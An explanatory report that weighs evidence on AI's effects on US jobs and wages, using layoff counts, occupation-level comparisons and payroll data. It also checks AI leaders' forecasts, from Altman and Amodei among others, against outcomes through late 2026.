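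Economists disagreed about what even this simple report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" and argued that an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links slower hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs. These explanations could all be true.

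The clearest count of layoffs that companies attributed to AI comes from Goldman Sachs, which found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). By comparison, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that US payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March. Even if AI caused every layoff in Goldman's count, the monthly average would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in payrolls.

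The count can be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Most importantly, a firm that stops replacing people who leave can shrink for years without laying anyone off, and none of those lost jobs appear in the count.

Layoff counts also leave out the jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above their earlier trend. Subtracting the layoffs gives a net gain of 111,000, but that figure means little because the building work ends when the data centres are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to have moved into it. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Job losses in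 these fields may seriously affect workers long before they change the national rate.

Comparisons within occupations are more informative than layoffs or national totals. According to 新智元, entry-level employment has fallen by 7.7–19% and starting pay by 4.2% in the occupations most affected by AI, while jobs and pay for experienced staff have held steady or risen. The gap may not be entirely due to AI. Although a general slowdown might be expected to hurt both groups, it could hurt beginners more, because firms that expect a bad year often stop recruiting first.

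Imas and colleagues predict that wages will fall first, which is equally hard to test with national figures. Hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's purchasing power fell slightly, but inflation alone could explain that. Stronger evidence would be a fall in pay in occupations where agents do well, relative to similar occupations where they do badly.

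### Predictions by AI company leaders

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. Companies started using agents during 2025, above all for programming. But that October the best agent still failed almost all the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, and the software company that ordered a doubling saw much of its rise in output only in early 2026. Altman's prediction was roughly right about adoption but too early about output for most firms, though the judgment on output depends on what counts as a material change.

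Dario Amodei made a more specific prediction in May 2025, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The earliest date in that range has passed with unemployment at about 4%, but the latest is May 2030. The reported decline in entry-level employment is in the direction Amodei expected but far smaller than half. For the prediction to come true, unemployment would have to rise by at least six percentage points in less than three and a half years, which has happened before only in severe crises. Because Amodei said only that this "could" happen, the prediction will be difficult to judge wrong even after its deadline.

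Messer predicts that AI will show up in the productivity statistics in five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. If the count starts at ChatGPT's release, that means between late 2027 and late 2030. The prediction is useful to check only if someone first decides how much faster productivity must grow and for how long. Quarterly growth has varied so much since 2022 that one good year would not be enough to confirm it.

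The boldest predictions are the hardest to tie to a date. Kapoor and colleagues cite AI company leaders who expect a century's worth of progress within a few years. In the essay they link to, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei applies this idea mainly to biology and medicine and counts the years from the arrival of "powerful AI", so people who disagree about whether it has arrived will also disagree about when the prediction is due. Amodei's later forecast of 10–20% annual growth is also hard to date because it describes what AI could enable without giving a year when such growth should begin.
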